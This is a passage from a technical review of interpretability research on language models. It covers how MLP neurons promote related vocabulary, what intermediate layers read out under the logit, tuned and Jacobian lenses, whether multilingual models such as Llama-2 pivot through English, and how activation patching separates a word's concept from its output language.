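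The same dot product shows which words a single MLP neuron promotes. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what happens when neuron j adds its output vector wⱼ, multiplied by its activation value aⱼ, to the state. Leaving aside the final normalisation, every token t, with unembedding row u_t, changes as follows:

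new probability of t ∝ old probability of t × exp(aⱼ (u_t · wⱼ))

Since u_t · wⱼ doesn't depend on the prompt, a researcher can compute it once for every token and rank the tokens by their values for that neuron. Suppose the value is 1.5 for *dog*, 1 for *puppy* and 0 for *table*. At an activation of 2, the neuron multiplies the weight of *dog* by e³ (about 20) and that of *puppy* by e² (about 7), and leaves that of *table* unchanged. Dividing each weight by the new total then gives the probabilities. A negative activation lowers the weights of *dog* and *puppy* instead.

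To find out whether such lists make sense to people, Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns that covered at least four of each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 list contains *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi*. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In WikiLM the figures were 55% and 23%. People evidently find patterns in random lists too, but patterns of meaning were much less common there. They covered only 4% of the tokens from random vectors, compared with 24.9% of GPT-2's top tokens.

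Reading the combined output of a whole MLP layer works less well. After the students excluded lists of punctuation and common function words, only 11.8% of GPT-2's top tokens fitted a pattern. The output sums the contributions of many neurons, which can obscure what each one adds.

A list also doesn't show why its words are related. *Coffee* and *sushi* share a topic. The *school* neuron in OPT makes *district* more likely, which has a different meaning but often follows *school*. Both pairs are associations, but only the link between *coffee* and *sushi* resembles the one between *dog* and *puppy*.

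Geva and colleagues then studied how words rise and fall in the ranking as a 24-layer GPT-2 builds its prediction. They scored the ten most influential neurons in a layer by how far each pushed a given word up or down. The strongest upward push averaged 8.5 when an MLP update moved the model's eventual answer into first place, but when an update removed a word from first place, the average push on that word was close to zero. So if *dog* replaces *cow* in first place, it is usually because some neurons raised *dog*, not because they suppressed *cow*. The last two layers are an exception, because a few neurons there push the leading word down strongly.

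The lists partly predict how neurons affect generated text. In one experiment, the researchers picked ten neurons whose lists contained words such as *safe* and *thank*, and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Newer models also have neurons whose output vectors align with tokens in the vocabulary, but the tokens listed for a neuron are often variants of one string. Among the first 20 neurons in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers, counting from zero), the best-aligned output vector has a dot product of 0.31 with *coming*, and the next tokens on its list include *Coming* and *Up*. Another neuron's list consists of *det*, *Det* and *DET*. Many of the others have a highest value of about 0.08, with lists such as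 *hazi*, *unders* and *Lak*. The clearest group of related meanings in this sample contains *disconnected*, *connection*, *connect* and *disconnect*, but its highest value is 0.087. Strong alignment is therefore a poor indicator of associative knowledge, at least in this small sample. The ranking also used absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish words a neuron promotes from words it suppresses. Across the whole model, the most strongly aligned neurons are mainly in the later layers.

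### The "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, examined the input side of all 458,752 neurons in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Davies passed one of each neuron's two input patterns through the unembedding matrix to list the vocabulary words it lines up with. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out for *dog*. Its list also contains *puppy* and the word for dog in other languages, so the same weights line up with both a related word and translations.

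This kind of list shows what the neuron responds to, but not how it affects the prediction. Davies tested the effect directly by fixing the neuron's value at different points from −500 to 500. After "My favourite animal is", strongly negative values pushed the probability of *dog* to zero, and strongly positive ones pushed it above 0.9. With the value fixed at 145, the chat version of the model always chose dogs when asked about its favourite animal.

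The input weights of a "California" neuron in the final layer line up with *California*, but when Davies fixed the neuron at a strongly *negative* value, *California* became almost certain to follow "I live in". Davies calls the reversed sign curious and does not explain it. A likely reason is that input weights don't determine the direction of the output. In Llama models, the value Davies fixed is also multiplied by a second value, from the neuron's other input pattern, before it reaches the output vector.

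Some words have no neuron of their own. A search for *Dumbledore* found a neuron for *wizard*, and fixing it at a high value made the chat model talk about wizards but not Dumbledore. *Sherlock Holmes* did have a dominant neuron. Davies suggests this is because the model saw more text about Holmes during training, but two characters are too few to test that explanation.

The clamping results show that the "dog" neuron can control whether the model predicts *dog*, but Davies measured only the probability of that word, so we can't tell from them how clamping affects *puppy* or *chien*. An answer about a terrier isn't evidence of an effect on those words, since a model that has just written about dogs will go on to write dog-related words.

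### Separating a word's own components from shared ones

A researcher could test whether a word's neurons also support related words by disabling those neurons and measuring the effect on both the target and the related words. Raw probabilities make the results easy to misread. Suppose a model has only four possible answers, with logits of 6 for *dog*, 5 for *chien*, 4.5 for *puppy* and 1 for *table*. The table shows the probabilities with no change and after three different changes. The last column gives the logit of *puppy* minus the logit of *table*.

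| Change in logits | *dog* | *chien* | *puppy* | *table* | *puppy* minus *table* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.4% | 3.5 |
| *dog* −3 | 8% | 57% | 34% | 1% | 3.5 |
| *dog*, *chien* and *puppy* −3 | 58% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 0.5 |
| *dog* −3, *chien* and *puppy* −1 | 18% | 49% | 30% | 2% | 2.5 |

In the second row, the ablation removes something specific to *dog*. Softmax redistributes the probability that *dog* loses, so the probabilities of *chien* and *puppy* more than double although nothing else about them has changed. A researcher who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the removed component had been suppressing *puppy*.

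The third row is what the loss of a shared "canine" component would look like. *Dog* loses only five percentage points, so a test that tracked *dog* alone might dismiss the component as unimportant. The clue is *table*, whose probability rises almost twentyfold. (A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens, which together could take a much larger share.)

Many real components would probably fall somewhere in between, as in the last row. In that row, the ablation lowers the logits of *chien* and *puppy*, but their probabilities still rise because the logit of *dog* falls further. A rise in an associate's probability therefore does not show that the ablation left its logit unchanged.

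Comparing each related word with an unrelated one solves this problem. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

ln(p_puppy / p_table) = logit(puppy) − logit(table)

This gap stays at 3.5 when the ablation affects only *dog*. It falls to 0.5 when the component supports all three words equally.

One unrelated word isn't enough, however. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising the logit of *table* by 3 would give exactly the same percentages as lowering the other three by 3. A careful test would use many unrelated words in both languages. *Table* is a particularly awkward choice because it is also a French word. A component that favours English might lower *dog* and *puppy* but not *chien*, and *table* couldn't show whether other English words fell too.

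Backup components could make even a clean result misleading. If a component supports both *dog* and *puppy*, but another neuron takes over only for *puppy* when that component is disabled, the component will look specific to *dog*.

### Priming and free association

Psychologists have long studied related words without measuring neurons, and some of their experiments also work on language models. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested early-2023 versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter open model. Each model first received a set of sentences, such as one about a man accepting a *post* in an accountancy firm. It then had to give an associate for each word in a list of ambiguous words. For *post*, an answer such as *work* counts as a response to the job meaning, while *mail* does not.

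ChatGPT's answers matched the primed meaning 53% of the time after a sentence that used the ambiguous word in that sense, and 33% of the time without one. For Vicuna, the figures were 32% and 15%. When the sentence used a synonym instead, such as *job*, the figures were 38% for ChatGPT and 19% for Vicuna, neither significantly higher than with no sentence.

The synonym's weak effect suggests that the models depend on the same word being repeated. If the first sentence had left the idea of employment active, *job* should have worked about as well as *post*. Attention is a plausible mechanism because the first sentence is still in the prompt, and a head at the second *post* can copy information from the first. But the experiment recorded only answers, so it can't confirm that any head did this or identify any neurons involved. Both models are also more than three years old.

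Free-association tests drop the priming sentences and ask for the first words that come to mind. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku more than 12,000 cue words from an existing human study. Each model produced three associates per cue, and the researchers repeated every request 100 times. After cleaning the data, they counted about 117,000 distinct responses from people and 105,000 from Llama 3, but only 41,000 from Mistral and 15,000 from Haiku. The variety of a model's answers also depends on how much randomness sampling allows and how much probability the model assigns to its top answer, so Haiku's low count doesn't mean that it has learned fewer associations.

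The wording of a prompt can affect the associations a model gives. Mistral gave *input*, *output* and *association* far more often than people did, even where they made little sense. The prompt contained the labels "Input" and "Output" and asked for words that the model would "associate" with the cue. It seems to have primed these responses, which makes them poor evidence of what Mistral associates with *flower* or *monkey*.

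Abramski and colleagues also built networks from the answers by linking each cue to its responses, then simulated activation spreading from word to word. The activation patterns correlated with human performance in a task where people decide whether a string of letters is a word. The simulated activation spreads through a network of answers, not through the models' neurons, so a link from *dog* to *puppy* would look the same whether the model had a shared "canine" feature, similar unembedding rows for the two words, or a separate neuron for the phrase.

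### Words that are active but unsaid

Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find words that never reach the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a variant of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. Before the final step, it multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final states at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It therefore lists words that the state tends to make the model produce, whether as the next token or later.

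In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed lists of words. After *shark* alone, the readout contained *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*. The researchers then used lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any one time. A single colour word after eight animals displaced most of the animals.

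The study interprets this as a representation of the category, a shared feature spread over the directions for its members. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The model may be predicting another animal because the text is a list of animals, and the lens is designed to include predictions about later text. The directions for related words also overlap, so a state that contains only the direction for *shark* could raise the ranking of *whale* too. In other analyses, the researchers removed some of this overlap by looking for a small set of directions that together reconstruct the state, but the list experiment used plain rankings.

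Stronger evidence comes from replacing an unstated word in the model's state. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", *spider* appears in the readout but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the *spider* component of the state with an *ant* component, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, random replacements produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of trials.

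If the direction for *spider* contained some of the direction for *8*, swapping the animals would change the answer even if the model never retrieved the number of legs. To test for this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses *spider* before it has computed the answer.

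A single direction can give access to several associations. Replacing the direction for *France* with the one for *China* made the model answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It mostly failed where the original word was weak in the readout. The successes suggest that later layers can retrieve the fact a question requires, so the state need not contain everything associated with a word.

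These experiments concern directions in the residual stream, so they don't identify the neurons involved. The readable words also account for at most 10% of the state's variation, so most of what Claude represents about a shark may never appear in a list of these words.

### Telling a model not to say a word

Instructions can make a word active even when they tell the model to avoid it. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude had to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits. *Orange* ranked first in the readout at several layers and *lemon* sometimes appeared, though neither word was in the instruction. Telling the model to ignore a concept produced lower readings for that concept than telling it to focus on it, but higher readings than giving no instruction. Mentioning a concept could raise its reading almost as much as asking the model to think about it.

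A concept could become active without affecting the output. When told not to think about a named concept, the model still copied the sentence perfectly each time, although the concept appeared among the top five words at some point in nearly every trial. In one example task, the model needed the early-layer directions for a concept to avoid mentioning it, but not to name it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied when a model uses a word it has been told to avoid. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on 2,500 questions with one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word more often when the word had been more likely without the ban. The word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

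Among words in the highest range, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it failed. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a failure means the word stayed likely enough for the model to produce it. The ban made the word more likely in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore prime it, but in most failures the ban was ineffective or too weak.

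The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention does not explain why the model fails.

Under the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 22 (counting from zero), and its probability differed between successes and failures only after that. In the final layer, attention lowered the word's logit slightly and the MLP raised it strongly. For the words that were most likely to begin with, the MLP added 12.4 to the logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

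Rana then patched states from the run without the ban into the run with it, at the position where the answer begins. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 but by no more than 0.07 at any earlier layer. In failures, patching at layers 20 to 25 lowered the probability by up to 0.15, as one would expect if the ban had primed the word. Patching at layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect, but those layers may still process the ban, because later layers can get information about it from positions that weren't patched.

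Rana measured only the forbidden word's probability, so the results don't show whether a ban also affects related words. A ban on *dog* might make only that word less likely, in which case *chien* and *puppy* would take its place, as they do in the second row of the table. It might instead make every word related to dogs less likely.

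## What intermediate layers predict, and whether models translate through English

Llama-2 favours "flower" partway through translating the French *fleur* into the Chinese 花, although the prompt contains no English. One explanation is that the model translates *fleur* into English first, then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues tested this idea in 2024, citing a 2023 news report that claimed such a model thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

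An intermediate layer's latent language is the one it appears to favour under a given method. Researchers still disagree about how strongly intermediate layers favour English. Even a strong preference for English wouldn't show that the model needs the English word to find the Chinese one.

### Prompts with one right answer

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 three tasks. The translation task, which includes the *fleur* prompt, used German, French and Russian as source languages and produced 353 prompts with Chinese as the target. In the repetition task, both sides of each line are Chinese, so the model only has to copy 花. In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills a gap in a sentence. For 花, the sentence describes something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

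Many words in these languages have no token of their own, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the right answer:

score of a language = sum of the logit-lens probabilities of all tokens that can begin the answer in that language

For English, the list includes *f*, *fl*, *flow* and *flower*, with and without a leading space. For 花, it includes the character's own token and the first of its three bytes, because Llama-2 can also produce characters byte by byte. The scores of two languages don't have to add up to one, since unrelated tokens can have most of the probability.

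The method fails if one token can begin the answer in both languages. Wendler and colleagues therefore dropped words such as the French *photographier*, which starts with the same token as "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

### Three phases in Llama-2

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent has a noticeable score in the first half of the layers. The English score then rises sharply around the middle layer. It falls as the Chinese score slowly rises, overtakes it and jumps in the last five layers. The pattern is the same in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and similar in Mistral-7B. The source language has a score of zero throughout, so the lens never shows *fleur* as a likely next word.

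The results vary more by language in the repetition task. The English word still rises first for German, French and Russian, even though copying a word requires no translation. For Chinese, the Chinese word rises at least as fast as the English one.

The researchers also measured two properties of the whole state in the 80-layer model. Entropy shows how widely the lens spreads its probability. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally probable, and 1 bit if two tokens shared all the probability equally. Token energy shows how closely the state h lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix:

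(token energy)² = average cos²(h, row) ÷ average cos²(row, row)

The first average covers all rows, and the second covers all pairs of rows. A value of 100% means the state lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical row does.

| Layers of Llama-2-70B | Entropy | Token energy | Language with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
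| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

In the middle phase, the lens assigns almost all of the probability to "flower", but this prediction reflects only a small part of the state. Most of the state points in directions that barely affect the logits, and these directions may hold the context, the target language or anything else that later layers need.

### English words and concepts near English

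Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. On this account, the state represents the idea of a flower, and "flower" scores well because training on mostly English text has made its row the best match for that idea. The last layers then turn the idea into a word of the target language. English would be a pivot for meaning, but the model wouldn't first produce an English word and then translate it.

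A simplified example shows how the lens could display English without any English step. Suppose only two numbers in the state affect the logits of "flower" and 花. The first measures how strongly the state represents the concept, and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. Let the row for "flower" be (0.9, −0.4) and the row for 花 be (0.6, 0.8), so the English row gives the concept more weight.

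| State (concept, language) | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9.0 | 6.0 | "flower" is 20 times as probable |
| (10, 2) | 8.2 | 7.6 | "flower" is 1.8 times as probable |
| (10, 6) | 6.6 | 10.8 | 花 is 67 times as probable |

The first state favours neither language and the second already leans towards Chinese, but the logit lens would show "flower" for both. The model would then appear to switch from English to Chinese, although in this example the Chinese part of the state simply grows.

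The real model could still translate through English, since a model that produced "flower" first would give the same readings. The low token energy fits the concept account, because a state that held little besides an English word should line up better with the vocabulary. But the energy could also be low if the state held an English word along with a lot of other information.

### Models trained on other languages

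If the preference for English comes from the training text, a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, which each have 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The table shows which languages predominate in each model's intermediate layers when they are read with the logit lens.

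| Model | Training text | Answer in Japanese | Answer in French | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | English, some Japanese | English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More English than Japanese | More Japanese than English |

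LLM-jp's latent language thus depends on the answer's language. Japanese is stronger when the answer is in Chinese, and English is stronger when it is in French. Swallow doesn't always follow this pattern. When it translates between French and Chinese, Japanese scores higher if the answer is in French than if it is in Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suspect that French–Chinese word pairs in Swallow's training text cause this, but they couldn't check.

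They also asked a few questions whose answers depend on culture, such as which month the school year starts in Japan (April). Intermediate layers favoured answers typical of the latent language's culture, and later layers moved towards the right answer for the target language. If larger tests confirm this, a latent language can affect the content of an intermediate prediction as well as its wording.

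In ordinary text, the English readings are concentrated in nouns and verbs. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that these words often appear in English before they appear in the output language, and that the share that do so varies between models. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) reports the share as about 70% for Gemma-2-27B and 50% for the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23, which had more multilingual training.

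Trinley and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23, a model for 23 languages, on 54 translation tasks. They compared the results with those from Llama 3.1-8B, whose training text was about 8% multilingual. When Aya-23 translates from English to Chinese, Japanese words also appear in layers 20 to 27. Llama 3.1 shows mostly English until the final layers. Aya-23 still gives English the highest scores in its intermediate layers, but this example can't establish whether it translates through English, because English is the source language.

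Across all the tasks, the paper reports that the two models differ significantly for eight of the 13 languages tested, although it lists only seven. The output language affected the readings more than the input language did, significantly changing the scores of 12 languages compared with seven. One would expect the logit lens to favor the words that the model is about to write.

### Three probes on the same states

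Most of these studies used the logit lens, so they share its biases. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, checked whether other methods find the same latent language in the same states. They tested up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B, the mainly English OLMo-2-7B and the more multilingual Apertus-8B. Apertus-8B scored 53.1% on a question-answering test covering 44 language groups, compared with 40.1% for Aya-23-8B and 27.7% for Llama-2-7B.

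Their second method, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction before the model's final step:

tuned lens at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training fits the matrix A_l and the vector b_l separately for each layer, so that the corrected state predicts the same output as the final layer. This helps when intermediate layers encode information differently from the last one, but it is a problem for latent language research because the final layer predicts Chinese when given a French–Chinese prompt. The correction could turn a state close to "flower" into 花, removing the signal researchers are looking for. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

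The third method doesn't use the vocabulary. Bayazit and colleagues recorded each layer's states on text in each candidate language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them, which describes a cloud of points by its centre μ and its spread Σ. The clouds together form a Gaussian mixture model. For a new state, the probe calculates how well each cloud accounts for it:

probability of language k = N(h; μ_k, Σ_k) ÷ sum of N(h; μ_j, Σ_j) over all candidate languages j

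Here N is the height of the Gaussian curve at h. A state near the centre of the French cloud counts as French, whatever word the logit lens shows. Shani and Basirat (2025) introduced this approach in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* and found only weak signs of a dominant language in the middle layers, and only for a fraction of tokens.

Bayazit and colleagues first used the logit lens on prompts for translation between languages other than English. English often scored high over many layers in Llama-2, less so in Aya-23, and least in Apertus. They then took states from the middle of exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, where no list of right answers exists. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from these intermediate states and used a classifier to identify the language of each.

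The logit lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens or the mixture model did. The tuned lens favoured the language of the question. The mixture model also gave that language more probability than the logit lens did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The difference was largest for moderately multilingual models, such as Llama-3.1.

However, the mixture model doesn't always find less English. In Aya-23, the number of states that most resemble English rises markedly but temporarily. Apertus has almost no such states, though many of its states resemble a third language, neither English nor the language of the question, more than they resemble the language of the question. According to the mixture model, OLMo-2's languages are clearly separate at nearly every layer, but its decoded continuations are still biased toward English.

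Wendler and colleagues' token energy measurements suggest how both readings could be right. If most of a state has little effect on the logits, that part could preserve the question's language while the rest lies closest to English words. Unlike the logit lens, the mixture model can detect the part that preserves the question's language. An OLMo-2 state could then be recognisably French and still produce English when decoded early.

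High confidence from the mixture model also warrants some caution, because Bayazit and colleagues' version treats each dimension as independent evidence. If 200 dimensions each favour French over English by only 5%, together they favour French by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000 to 1. One language can therefore get nearly all the probability even when the state is only slightly closer to that language's cloud.

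Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Apertus from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens and found that the two kinds of probe rarely indicated the same language at any stage. In OLMo-2, the mixture model separated the languages from the first checkpoint onward, whereas the logit-lens readings took the first 20–30% of training to stabilize. Later training to follow instructions made little difference, even though it often uses less multilingual data.

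There is no independent record of a model's latent language, so we can't tell from the comparison which probe is right. But the comparison shows that a claim such as "Llama-3.1 works in English" depends partly on the probing method.

### Latin spellings before other scripts

The logit lens sometimes shows romanized words as well as English ones. When Llama-2-7B translates the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of *darwaza*, the Hindi word in Latin letters, appear at some of layers 20 to 29 before the Hindi script does. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) call this latent romanization in *RomanLens*.

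Saji and colleagues measured it mainly in Gemma-2-9B-IT, by romanising each correct answer and checking whether any matching token had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. Such tokens appeared for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. This model therefore probably doesn't produce *hua*, the Latin spelling of 花, as an intermediate step when it answers the *fleur* prompt.

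Romanised tokens appear more often at the end of a word than at the start, which makes it doubtful that the Latin spelling helps the model choose the word. When the model is about to write the first token of the answer, a romanised token appears in at most about 1% of cases at any layer for most languages. The share reaches up to 20% for the last token, after the model has already written the rest of the word in its native script. Saji and colleagues suggest that the first token is harder to choose, and that the model settles later ones early enough for the Latin form to show. Romanisation would then be at least as much a by-product of an easy prediction as a step between concept and word.

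When models were asked to answer in Latin letters, the answer emerged one or two layers earlier than it did in the native script. The Latin form therefore takes fewer layers to produce, but a model could produce either form without first producing the other.

*The Latin Substrate* studied transliteration, which changes a word's script but keeps its sound. It tested Malayalam words with five target scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Greek. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five, and more often than Saji and colleagues had found in translation. Because transliteration preserves pronunciation, a Latin spelling is a more natural intermediate step there than in translating *fleur*.

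The study also changed the model's states. For each layer, it calculated the average difference between the states for romanised and native-script sentences in Hindi and Arabic. Adding this difference turned output in other scripts, such as Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, into Latin letters in most cases. Subtracting it led to different scripts, sometimes moving Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic.

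Patching attention heads gave a similar asymmetry:

- With activations from Hindi-script prompts patched into five late heads at every step, all the romanised prompts produced Hindi script. Patching only the first generated token worked for 36%, and five random heads never worked.
- In the opposite direction, patching produced Latin script for 77% of prompts when it continued throughout the answer, and for 4% when it affected only the first token.
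- Disabling the ten strongest heads turned 20% of native-script answers into Latin script, but no Latin answers into native script.

These results concern the choice of output script, and they support the study's claim that Latin script is closer to the model's default and that other scripts depend on a small set of heads. To show that the model needs a romanised word to produce a native-script one, researchers would have to remove the romanised form from the intermediate state and find that the native-script answer gets worse.

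### How tokens and answer lists affect the readings

The logit lens predicts one token, while most of the words in these studies have several. This could skew the results toward English even if the model itself has no bias toward it. "Flower" is a single token in Llama-2, so one row of the unembedding matrix can match the whole concept. The Russian word for flower, *цветок*, may start with a fragment that also begins many unrelated words, and the row for that fragment can't match the concept nearly as well. If a state represents only the concept, the lens would then favour English until later layers add information about the Russian spelling.

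Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain their repetition results. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and of these four languages only Chinese avoids the English-first pattern. But their Estonian results count against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtakes English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese does.

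Shared spellings cause a different error. *Fleur* and "flower" can both begin with the token *fl*. Suppose an intermediate layer gives *fl* a probability of 0.4, entirely as the start of *fleur*, and gives the full word "flower" 0.1. French then scores 0.4 and English 0.5, because *fl* counts for both. When the scores are scaled to add up to one, English gets 56%, but it should get 20%. Wendler and colleagues removed such words. Bayazit and colleagues kept them, so their English scores may be too high for languages in Latin script. The English signal in Apertus, already weak, would then be even weaker.

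Chinese and Japanese have the same problem. The word for "principle" is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese, so its first character can't identify the language. Zhong and colleagues chose words whose written forms differ and multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each word. But multiplying penalises languages whose words split into many tokens, because each extra token lowers the product. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.25, while a single token with 0.5 scores 0.5. Adding up the probabilities of possible first tokens, on the other hand, tends to overstate a score.

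Trinley and colleagues admit that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese probably remains in their data, so the Japanese detected in Aya-23 could partly be early signs of the Chinese answer. Overlap alone doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 showed so little Japanese on the same words, but the two models also have different tokenizers.

For running text, *LinguaMap* (2026) joins decoded tokens into whole words before identifying their language, which avoids some of the ambiguity of word fragments. Romanised forms are harder to handle. Some tokenizers split a single Hindi character into several bytes, and the lens can't show these bytes as readable text. Saji and colleagues also accepted any part of the romanised word in the middle of an answer, so short fragments could match by chance. Checking each state against the romanised form of an unrelated word would show how often this happens.

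The results also depend on the list of accepted answers, because a synonym missing from the list counts for no language. Rescaling the language scores to sum to 100% can then make a weak signal look decisive. If English scores 0.015, French scores 0.005 and unlisted tokens get the rest, English gets 75% after rescaling, even though the two languages together had only 2% of the probability. Bayazit and colleagues kept the original scores for their layer-by-layer curves but rescaled them to calculate which language dominates.

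### What remains of the English pivot

The Chinese results for Llama-2 avoid most of these problems. Every answer is a single token in both languages, and Chinese and English words share no characters. A missing synonym could lower a score, but it is unlikely to produce the same rise and fall of English in three model sizes. In Llama-2's middle layers, the part of the state that affects the logits is closer to the English answer than to the Chinese one. The preference also varies with training, since LLM-jp favours Japanese in cases where Llama-2 favours English, with the same scoring and words.

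Neither result requires the model to translate through English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a different method, which expresses what the MLPs compute as a small number of active features. It found that the middle layers had features common to all the languages, however much of the training text was English. This fits a shared concept space better than translation into English and back out. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* reports that directions derived from English text are better at steering a model towards a topic, even when the output is in another language. That would follow if the shared space lay closer to English, but English directions might also work better because the models represent English text more accurately.

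Words with several meanings in English offer a more direct test. The French *printemps* means only the season, while the English "spring" can also mean a metal coil. If a model retained only the English word, it should sometimes translate *printemps* into Chinese as 弹簧, the word for the coil. If it consistently chose the season even while the lens showed "spring", its state would have to contain more of the meaning than the English word does. Activation patching has produced evidence that models represent meaning separately from language. However, some MLP outputs during word translation resemble English words, so English could still contribute to the calculation even if the model doesn't fully translate the word into English first.

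## Separating what a word means from the language it is written in

The logit lens shows which words an intermediate state makes most likely, but not whether the state represents the meaning of *fleur* apart from any particular language. Activation patching tests this more directly. A researcher can copy a state from one translation into another and check whether the meaning and the language always change together. If the model represents them separately, the researcher should be able to change either one without changing the other.

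### Copying a book into a lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this test mainly on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers (numbered from zero here). They used two prompts, each with five solved examples. In the donor prompt, which supplies the activation, the task is to translate the German *Buch* ("book") into Italian. In the receiving prompt, the task is to translate the French *citron* ("lemon") into Chinese.

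The researchers saved the donor's residual stream after one layer, at the last token of the prompt, the quotation mark that opens the answer. They replaced the state at the same layer and position in the receiving run with this saved state, then ran the remaining layers. The rest of the receiving prompt stayed the same, so later layers could still use information from *citron* and the Chinese examples.

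Since the prompts differ in both concept and output language, there are four possible answers:

| | Answer in Chinese (receiving prompt) | Answer in Italian (donor prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| **LEMON** (receiving prompt) | 柠檬: the copied state changes neither | *limone*: it changes the language only |
| **BOOK** (donor prompt) | 书: it changes the concept only | *libro*: it changes both |

The researchers scored the answers as Wendler and colleagues had, but also accepted synonyms from a multilingual dictionary.

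Across 200 pairs of prompts, copying at layers 0 to 11 left the answer as 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon"). At layers 12 to 16 the favoured answer was *limone* (Italian for "lemon"), and from layer 16 or 17 onwards it was *libro* (Italian for "book").

*Limone* is the most informative of these answers because the donor prompt isn't about lemons and the receiving prompt contains no Italian. The copied state must therefore have carried the choice of Italian but not yet the concept BOOK, and the later layers then took the concept LEMON from the receiving prompt. So at the last position, the output language is in place by about layer 12 and the concept about four layers later.

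The early layers have no effect because the state there contains nothing about the particular translation. Dumas and colleagues tried a donor prompt with the same layout but random words and languages, which made the task impossible. Copying from it at layers 0 to 11 did no harm. Even a donor prompt with @ signs in place of quotation marks did little damage at layers 5 to 11. By that depth, the state probably just marks where the answer starts, whatever symbol was used. When they shuffled the donor prompt's characters, which also destroyed the layout, the right answer became very unlikely.

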